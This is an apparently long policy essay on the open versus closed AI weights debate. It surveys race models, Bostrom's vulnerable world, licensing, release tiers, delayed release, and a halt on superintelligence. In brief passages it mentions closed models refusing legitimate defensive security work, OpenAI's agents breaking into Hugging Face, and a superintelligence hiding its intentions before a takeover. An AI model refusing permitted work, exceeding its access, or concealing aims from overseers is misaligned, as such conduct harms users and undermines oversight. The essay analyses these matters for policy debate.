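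"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper that models a race to build advanced AI, described real teams as close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard the task would be. That has changed, since developers now publish test results and can try one another's products. Open weights reveal even more about a model and help weaker teams catch up. In the paper's model, a smaller lead means less safety, and Bostrom later raised the same worry about openness.

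The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. The first AI decides everything, so there is no prize for coming second. Precautions always slow a team down, although in real markets customers may prefer a more reliable product. The teams also care about beating one another, and if *e* were 0, nobody would skimp on precautions. The percentages illustrate what follows from these assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger.

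The model also covers only accidents. A single team would have no rivals to beat and no reason to skimp on safety, so a monopoly looks perfectly safe. But the model leaves out misuse and counts the race as a success even if the winner uses its AI to rule everyone else, so this result won't reassure someone who fears lasting rule by a few.

A few closed rivals are still in a race. In the table, two hostile teams that know each other's strength have a 42 per cent chance of disaster, even though neither has published anything. Keeping weights private may stop others from joining the race, but it doesn't make the leaders trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust or agree on common aims. They also suggest sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, which sounds more like OpenAI's original plan than the restricted route.

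### The vulnerable world and the price of protecting it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. A government that learned this first could ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would soon make the same discovery. The government could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in what Bostrom considers the optimistic version, many cities would be destroyed.

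Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, the world will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for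 over a decade.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder regardless of punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He guesses that talking half of them out of it would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the rest would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe.

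The only general protection Bostrom finds is to catch attackers before they act. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Every country would need something equally reliable, because an attacker could otherwise work from one that refused, so he also wants much stronger global governance. Such a system could take many years to build, while the warning before an attack might be only days.

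Bostrom admits that surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says little about how to prevent these outcomes and doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these risks. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned about relying too much on governance.

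For AI, the argument could support restricting the most dangerous models to avoid the Panopticon, because watching a few developers is much less intrusive than watching everyone who might have downloaded a model. Bostrom makes a similar proposal for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. But if other people can later build an equally dangerous model cheaply, supervising the original developers no longer helps, and restriction only delays the choice between surveillance and vulnerability. Bostrom thinks even a little extra time is useful, particularly if people spend it developing defences.

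The system that would protect the world from one malicious person is also an excellent tool for helping a few people stay in power, so anyone who accepts the argument for concentrated control has to decide which danger is greater.

### Standards, supervision and licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the proposal that Howard attacked. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covers models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

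They thought that rules about use would not be enough because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that the public can use, and capabilities spread quickly. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had apparently developed a model that beat it on many tests. Other researchers took longer to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but they published a similarly capable system within about two years.

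The proposal begins with safety standards. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control them, and would let outside experts examine them. The results would determine whether and how a company could release a model, and the company would repeat the assessment if important new information appeared. Regulators would learn what companies are doing through reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, governments could start with voluntary certificates, or give an authority the power to fine companies and keep them out of the market.

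A licence is the strictest option. Companies might need one before they deploy a frontier model widely, as drug makers need approval before they sell a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues add that a licence for development may also be necessary, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use it internally. American laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens already must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

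The paper's proposal was more cautious than Howard's essay suggests. It recommended licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also called open-source AI potentially "an important public good", and compared holding back dangerous capabilities to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. However, a software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks or months, whereas nobody knows when it would become safe to publish a model that can design a biological weapon, so a temporary restriction could last a very long time.

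The paper warns that regulation can strengthen the companies already ahead, and it calls on lawmakers to counter this. Governments could help smaller developers pay for compliance. To keep the regulator independent, it suggests consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating staff, and making officials wait before they join a company they used to regulate. These are sensible ways to protect a regulator from the companies, but they do much less to stop a company from abusing a model nobody else has, or a government from refusing licences to its opponents.

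Toh and Jain would restrict users as well as developers, which comes close to the future Howard feared. Anyone could download small models designed for learning, researchers might have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, which would record everything those organisations did with them. They recommend that an independent body assign each model to a group.

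### Nonproliferation among rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material, which rival powers may possess but all want to keep from terrorists. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into three parts. Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips, using export licences, inspections and features in the chips that report their location. Companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Companies that offer models to the public as a service would also filter harmful requests and check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous capabilities, and governments would test these safeguards. For these safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues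 prefer legal liability to licences, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. If somebody used a model to cause severe harm, its developer would be presumed partly responsible.

They want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist, but they would not ban open weights in general. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because a terrorist is much more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. They don't try to make American laboratories safe from Chinese spies, because that would take years and drive away many foreign researchers, and because they would rather have the superpowers compete in other areas, such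 as making chips and drones.

They therefore rely on a balance between states to check concentrated power. They expect any government that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks on training to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already deters such attempts. The threat of sabotage may discourage a bid for world domination, but it also gives states a reason to attack one another whenever they misread a rival's project. It also doesn't protect people whose own government uses AI against them.

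Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the state give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's AI computing power. Only that citizen could use the share or rent it out, which would give them some of the bargaining power that workers now have when they threaten to strike. They prefer this to handing out money, which a later government could stop doing, but a later government might also cancel the keys. Their plan would make that easier because they want AI chips to stop working unless a trusted authority regularly approves them, and whoever controls the approvals could switch off the citizens' shares.

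### A single project

Merging all the teams would end the race. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Others have suggested an international consortium, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states run together. Such a consortium would resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority.

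Hendrycks and colleagues oppose both and argue mainly against the American version. They expect it to gather chips and researchers at a remote site that satellites could easily observe and missiles could reach. They argue that China would not wait for the United States either to succeed and dictate terms or to lose control of its AI, so the project could start the conflict it was meant to win. In the race model, a national project may therefore leave two teams with high enmity instead of one team with no rival.

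An international project could avoid this if all the major powers joined. Several governments would also have to agree on how to use the result, which is a better check than a single government's promise. But Bostrom's warning about world government applies here too, since no outside power could resist if the wrong people took control. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers without discussing who would supervise the merged team.

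### What Amodei proposes

In Anthropic's July 2026 answer to the open letter, Amodei rejected a ban on open weights and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, though he is often described as the main opponent of open weights. Reports at the time suggested that American officials might forbid companies in the United States to use Chinese open models. Amodei argued that this would hardly affect criminals and terrorists because it would mainly restrict legitimate American businesses.

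He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of its own people. Whether the model has open weights makes no difference to this danger. His second concern is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may carry a higher risk.

He asks for three measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should also crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes proposals that could exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups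 and universities. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too.

The July statement does not say what should happen to a model that fails. In June 2026, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, and mandatory tests would have little effect without a power like that. But a government with this power could also block releases for bad reasons, and the July statement proposes no safeguard against this.

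Hendrycks and colleagues want several responsible states to hold advanced AI and restrain one another, while Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. If he succeeds, the strongest AI will be in the hands of a few American companies and their government. The statement does not discuss who will check them, which even someone who trusts them more than the Chinese Communist Party may want to know. The Decoder also reports critics' objections that chip controls encourage China to build up its own chip industry, and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique.

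Amodei's argument about open weights is strongest for biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Even when scientists design a vaccine fast, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions, and a better AI model cannot do all of that overnight. Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should confirm or refute. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

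Sacks and other critics suspect a commercial motive, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed laboratories benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese models would have protected American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. His opposition to the ban is some evidence for this. So is Anthropic's support for a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

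His answer is less convincing for the measures he does support. Limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, whatever their effect on national security. Mandatory testing could also favour closed models, for the reason Howard gave about safety guarantees.

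## Proposals that reject the choice between the two

Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital-policy research at the British think tank Demos, thinks the argument over open and closed AI rests on three false choices. On a podcast of the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, she said that people argue as if a model must be fully open or fully closed, as if all models need the same answer, and as if the answer must be permanent. But a developer can let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. Governments can be strict about frontier models and leave smaller ones alone. A company can keep a model closed while it studies how people use it, then open it later. As an example of partial openness, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) cites Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models with much, but not all, of the data it used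 to build them.

Seger also points out that the weights are enough for most misuse, while many of the benefits of openness require the training code, the data and a record of the developer's decisions as well. A company that publishes only weights therefore creates most of the danger but only part of the benefit. This argument slightly understates the value of open weights, since a dissident or a small company may need nothing else.

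People who favour open release often say that it "democratises" AI. Seger thinks the word covers four aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and giving the public a say in how it is governed. Seger considers public control the most important, because most people will never build AI but everyone will be affected by decisions about it. Published weights mainly help people build. Taxes could share the profits of a closed model, and a board with democratic backing could decide whether a company may release it. Access, ownership and oversight can therefore vary separately in principle, but a board that doesn't hold the weights relies on the company to obey it, and a company with a powerful enough model may be able to ignore the board.

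Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez made a similar case in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* in June 2026. They accept that unsafe AI and concentrated power are both dangers, but reject open release and tight control as simple remedies. They argue that private investors are unlikely to pay for enough open frontier models, and that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on such models after release. Weaker open models are safer but do not reduce the laboratories' power. Tight control makes regulators depend on the companies they regulate, because almost everyone who understands frontier models works for those companies.

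Governments kept the details of nuclear weapons secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with officials. Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions whose experts could do the same for AI, with permanent funding from governments, donors and industry, and with access to models that does not depend on the laboratories' permission. They admit that the frontier laboratories began with similar aims and changed when they needed private money. Independent experts would make it harder to hide a dangerous model or an abuse of power, but they could not stop either by themselves, just as the nuclear scientists' warnings did not prevent an arms race.

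### Release tiers set by tests

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making a model's openness depend on what it can do in tests. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Most models would remain free to download. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

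Tiers mainly reduce misuse. Developers would have to pay for vetting and monitoring, and the public would lose access to models above the threshold. Nearly every capable developer would also have to cooperate, because if one company withholds a dangerous model and another publishes its equal, an attacker can use the published one. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a possible biological and chemical risk. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, although those benchmarks do not measure that risk.

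In the tier for vetted downloads, somebody can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they leave the developer in control of the research.

Deciding where to draw the line is also hard. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and treated general models as a possible future concern, while the RAND Corporation warned that general models were quickly approaching expert level. Both agreed that the systems of the time could not create a biological threat without skilled people, but their reports implied different rules.

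The effect of a fixed capability limit on open models also changes over time. In 2026, Interconnects expected American officials to ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and estimated that open models would get there within six months. If closed models kept improving after that, the gap between what the public could download and what a few companies had would grow every year. Accepting that gap may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but it is the kind of outcome that people worried about concentrated power fear.

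The American government had not adopted anything like this by August 2026. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess 2026) reports that the government's voluntary review of frontier models exempted American open-weight models altogether. Tech Policy Press opposes both that exemption and a ban, arguing that a company should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, doubts that such compromises will satisfy defenders of open models. He argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government finds. He is right that the strongest demands for openness and for safety rule each other out, but Seger and Özcan do not make the strongest demand for openness. The practical question is how many models a tier system would hold back.

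### Older models on a schedule

Under delayed release, a laboratory sells access to its best model, then publishes the weights once it has a better one. Defenders can use the delay to find and fix weaknesses, and the public eventually gets the model.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposes a legal incentive for American laboratories to release open models. Developers around the world build on Chinese open models, partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. American laboratories want a "safe harbor" from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, so that they can cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claims this protection would have to publish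 capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

Giving laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security, in exchange for regular releases of their older models, could reduce both dangers a little. Cooperation would make theft and accidents less likely, and the releases would give everyone else more to build with. Congress would have to pass the law, the laboratories would have to want the protection enough to accept those terms, and an independent party would have to run the tests. The laboratories would lose some revenue and make their own models easier to copy, which is partly why they don't publish even old models now.

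The laboratories may not think the protection is worth that. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". If Kanter is right, the laboratories would be giving something up for protection they already have. But they don't seem sure that he is. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, and Lawfare suggests that they may have limited it to public models because they feared regulators. An agreement to slow development would be even riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as competitors restricting output. Laboratories that wanted to slow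 down together would therefore gain the most from an exemption that covered such agreements.

The exchange also has a problem with timing. The memo says releases must be good enough to beat Chinese open models, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it acknowledges that the range where all three conditions hold may be narrow. It cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap is similar on other tasks, an American model released after a year's delay would already be behind, so the delay would have to be about half a year or less.

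That may be long enough to repair important software. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that restricting access for two months made sense when open models were at least six months behind, but may no longer make sense. The delay is much too short for biology, where defences can take years. A model that could help somebody make a virus in January can still do so in July, even if better models exist by then. Waiting only helps if somebody uses the time to build defences. The independent tests should catch such a model, but the scheduled release then stops for the models that matter most to people who fear concentrated power.

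### A research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons because he wants independent researchers to be able to work at the frontier of AI. Universities, companies and the public would share this institution, which would have its own supply of computing power and access to the best models. Governments and donors would help pay for it, and companies would contribute to research that they did not own. Konwinski says he does not want "openness at all costs", and he takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

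Konwinski's main example is the internet. Telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to build closed networks, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made protocols that anyone could use without permission. He also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge mistakes. This is a good reason to let more people study AI, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. Investigators learn from a plane crash and the next plane is safer, whereas nobody may be able to learn from the worst failures of AI.

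Money is the obvious difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reports that Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which has funded 15 research teams. That is less than a tenth of the cost of one such model. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories, but hopes scarcity will push it towards ideas they overlook. Such a commons could train researchers and check companies' claims, but it would do little to balance the companies' power. If it did catch up, it would have to decide whether to publish its own frontier model.

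### Publishing safety methods and keeping capabilities private

When Bostrom warned about openness in 2017, he made an exception for safety techniques. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay addressed mainly to governments, bases a policy on that exception. It predicts that states will take over the race to build advanced AI, and proposes that they keep their most capable models secret but publish their alignment methods, meaning the code, training procedures and tests that help make a system do what its developers intend. If the United States published a better way to detect a deceptive model, China could use it too, and both would be less likely to lose control of their AI.

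In terms of the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the aim is to reduce how much speed every team gives up to be safe, so that each has less reason to take risks. The publisher loses little if the method doesn't help rivals build stronger models, but the essay admits that some methods do. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful. The essay proposes removing the sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss.

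States would not do this willingly, so the essay proposes that legislatures compel them and international inspectors check compliance, as they do for nuclear material. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a milder requirement for private laboratories. Each would publish a small model that resembles its large one, so that outsiders could develop safety methods without access to the dangerous model. The paper cites research in which methods developed on small models also worked on frontier systems. However, some behaviour may appear only in the larger model.

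It is doubtful that publishing these methods would also reduce the danger of AI-enabled dictatorship, although *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* claims it would. The essay itself explains that dictators have always needed workers, soldiers and informers who might refuse to obey, and that AI could replace all of them. A dictator who fears losing control of an AI army has a reason not to build one, and a reliable alignment method removes that reason. Publishing such methods helps against misaligned systems, but it could therefore make lasting rule by a few somewhat easier.

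### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up some technologies more than others in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defence and decentralisation. He wants more work on things that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as clean indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. If people are harder to attack, it is less dangerous for everyone to have powerful tools and less tempting to give a few people control.

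This proposal needs the least cooperation of any here. A single donor can pay for better air filters, and they work whether or not OpenAI or China agrees. The proposal takes money and, above all, time, because somebody has to install the filters in millions of buildings before they help much.

Defence and decentralisation can also conflict. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Mowshowitz replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that attackers and defenders having the same model is bad, though it is worse if only attackers have the better one, and that defenders should get the better model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this by letting a consortium use its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But somebody has to choose the members,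 and *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement could break antitrust law.

Buterin does not think defence is enough if AI becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people at almost everything. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, he doubted that competitors would stay roughly level, because a small lead may grow. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. One version, much less decentralised than defences such as air filters, would use chips that stop working without regular approval from international bodies.

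### Handicapping the leader

On 10 June 2026, after Anthropic limited the use of its newest model for AI research, Jeremy Howard suggested what he called an easy way to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it (Howard, 2026, quoted on Willison's blog). "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. He added that this rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

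Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 on some scale and laboratory B's scores 90. Under Howard's rule, A can do research only with people and weaker models, while B can use A's model. B improves from 90 to 95, and then to 100. So far, the frontier has not moved, because B has only caught up. Howard seems to have this case in mind.

But B can go past 100. If it uses A's model to build one that scores 105, the frontier has advanced. B is now the leader and has to stop using its own best model, but A can use it and may reach 110. The frontier advances whenever one laboratory overtakes another. It may advance more slowly than if A could use its best model without interruption, particularly if A has more chips and better researchers, but it doesn't stand still by definition. To stop it, Howard would also have to forbid the other laboratories to do frontier research with the top model, which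 is close to the restriction he was attacking.

The rule reduces concentrated power because no laboratory can extend its lead by keeping its best tool to itself. But it also makes the race closer, and in the race model, a closer race goes with weaker precautions.

No leading laboratory has much reason to comply alone, because it would be giving its best research tool to rivals, who would then overtake it. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, argues that no frontier laboratory can afford to slow down, because all of them have to stay ahead of open models and each other. Laboratories in second or third place would like the rule, and a law could impose it on everyone. Strong teams in American sports leagues accept a similar rule, which gives weak teams first choice of new players, because they need opponents worth watching, but a leading AI company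 would be happy to have no rivals.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. A laboratory could avoid the top rank by keeping its best model secret and using it only internally, so the rule might encourage the secrecy that Howard dislikes. Outside evaluators might notice such a model if they had employee-like access to frontier companies, as Amodei proposed in September 2026.

Howard wrote that recursive self-improvement should be opened up and democratised as much as possible. He does not want a slowdown himself, and wrote that his proposal was for people who have the best model and say they want to slow down. He meant to show that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words. Anthropic could answer that it wants everyone to slow down together, and that stopping alone would only put a less careful company in front. That answer is consistent, though any laboratory can use the same excuse.

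### Stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks both routes lead to extinction. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend, and that one with other aims would probably kill everyone. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a company, a government or open-source volunteers build it, and MIRI wants all of them to stop. The idea reached Congress on 4 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (date from Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*).

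A halt has to begin before there is proof of danger. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, argues that campaigners should ask for action in advance only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals using open models to hack people, because society can see the early attacks and respond. Someone who accepts this argument could support a halt to frontier development and still defend today's open models.

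MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids research towards superintelligence. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, but for as long as the halt lasted they would go without everything that better AI might have provided, such as new medicines. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* objects that many proposals for a pause restrict companies but not armies. The treaty would address this by binding governments too.

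People who fear concentrated power mainly object that enforcing this would require an authority that inspects data centres everywhere, forbids some kinds of research and acts against countries that refuse. MIRI can reply that inspectors who keep everyone from having a superintelligence are less dangerous than a company that has one, and that several governments would supervise the inspectors. Chips also come from a few factories, so inspectors would not have to watch everybody.

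This reply weakens over time because the same model needs fewer chips as researchers find more efficient methods. The authority then has to inspect smaller clusters and control more research. If a superintelligence could one day run on ordinary computers, enforcement would begin to resemble Bostrom's Panopticon. The authority therefore needs much less power for a short halt than for a permanent one, but MIRI cannot say how long alignment research will take.

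### How much of the trade is left

Release tiers avoid the trade-off between openness and concentrated control for most models, but not for those above the cutoff for open release, which are the ones at issue in the dispute about catastrophe. Delayed release leaves the trade-off in place for a few months at a time, and indefinitely for any model that fails its tests. A research commons adds one more institution, probably a weaker one, to the few at the frontier. Howard's rule involves almost the same trade-off as open release, with a closer race in return for less concentrated power. A halt removes the choice between many owners of superintelligence and few, but requires people to trust whoever enforces it.

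Publishing safety methods and building defences are better proposals, because supporters of either open-source AI or concentrated control could adopt them now without giving up much. The two sides would still disagree about whether to publish the next frontier model.

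## Does releasing weights spread power?

Supporters of open weights accept the dangers of publishing them in order to spread power. If the leading companies and governments remain just as powerful as before, those dangers bring no such benefit. Whether publishing weights spreads power depends partly on the kind of power. A company has power over customers who cannot leave it, but the ability to build the next model and to run the most copies of it may matter more in the long run.

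### What a downloaded model lets people do

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export order required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not block only them, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, uses the case to argue that open weights give buyers a "credible right to exit". A company that holds the weights can move them to another host, and the developer cannot switch the model off, raise its price or forbid a particular use. Ramakrishnan, who runs an insurance business for AI, admits that leaving is harder than it sounds because engineers design their software around one model's behaviour. He suggests measuring a customer's freedom by how many weeks they need to switch models. Even with open models available, a customer who had never tested a second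 model could not have switched immediately when access was suspended.

Open weights also affect customers who stay with closed laboratories. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host open models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost for the same amount of text. If the closed laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, he expects a huge number of customers would switch, at least for easier work, and the laboratories know this. He compares open models to generic medicines, which keep old drugs cheap and push drug companies to work on new ones. The comparison also suggests a limit, since customers who need a frontier model, like patients who need the newest drug, still have to pay what its maker asks.

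Outsiders can also use an open model for work that a closed service blocks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) presents this as evidence that open weights help defenders. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which signed the July open letter, and he repeats the letter's point that outsiders can examine an open model themselves.

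### The objection from Widder, Whittaker and West

These gains for users are real, but Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, argue that people expect too much of "open" AI because they are thinking of open-source software. A programmer with a laptop can improve an open-source program and publish the result. Someone with a model's weights can adjust the model, but needs a great deal of computing power, data and skilled labour to train a better one. They write that a few large technology companies hold these resources (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Often the same companies own the cloud services and platforms through which a new product reaches users. A start-up that adapts an open model may therefore no longer depend on OpenAI but still pay Microsoft or Amazon for computing power.

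The three researchers developed the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They complain that powerful companies use vague claims about openness to influence policy, whether they praise it as good for democracy or condemn it as dangerous. In both cases, they say, people stop asking who owns the industry.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, but nobody else can rebuild the model from what is public. NVIDIA's (2026) description of the model lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. According to research notes titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot also released six engineering projects under permissive licences, including a system of sealed environments it used in training. These projects help other laboratories build models, but those laboratories still need the chips.

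Ramakrishnan concedes most of this. He agrees that nobody can send in a small correction to a file of weights, and that only a few organisations can afford to train a new base model. But he replies that open weights decentralise the operation of models even if development stays concentrated. A hospital or a foreign government that runs its own copy can decide what the copy does, which matters to it even if it could never have built the model.

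He also expects profits to move to other companies rather than spread widely. Linux, the open-source operating system, runs about 90 per cent of public cloud infrastructure, and a few cloud companies collect the profits. Google gave away the core of Android and profits from search and its app store. Open weights could similarly weaken OpenAI and Anthropic while strengthening Nvidia and the cloud companies. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which controls what the model can access and remember. A customer whose assistant has stored years of correspondence in a closed format may find it hard to switch, even if an equally good model is free.

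The objection refutes the idea that publishing weights gives everyone roughly equal power. It is a weaker argument against the more modest hope that no single company will have something nobody else can get. However, people who fear concentrated power would also worry if five cloud companies decided who may run powerful models, and publishing weights does not prevent that on its own.

### Who can run Kimi K3

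Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published files total 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 of them. Running the model takes more, because each chip also needs its own copy of certain parts and some working memory. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, gives 32 H100s as the practical minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, a single server of eight is enough.

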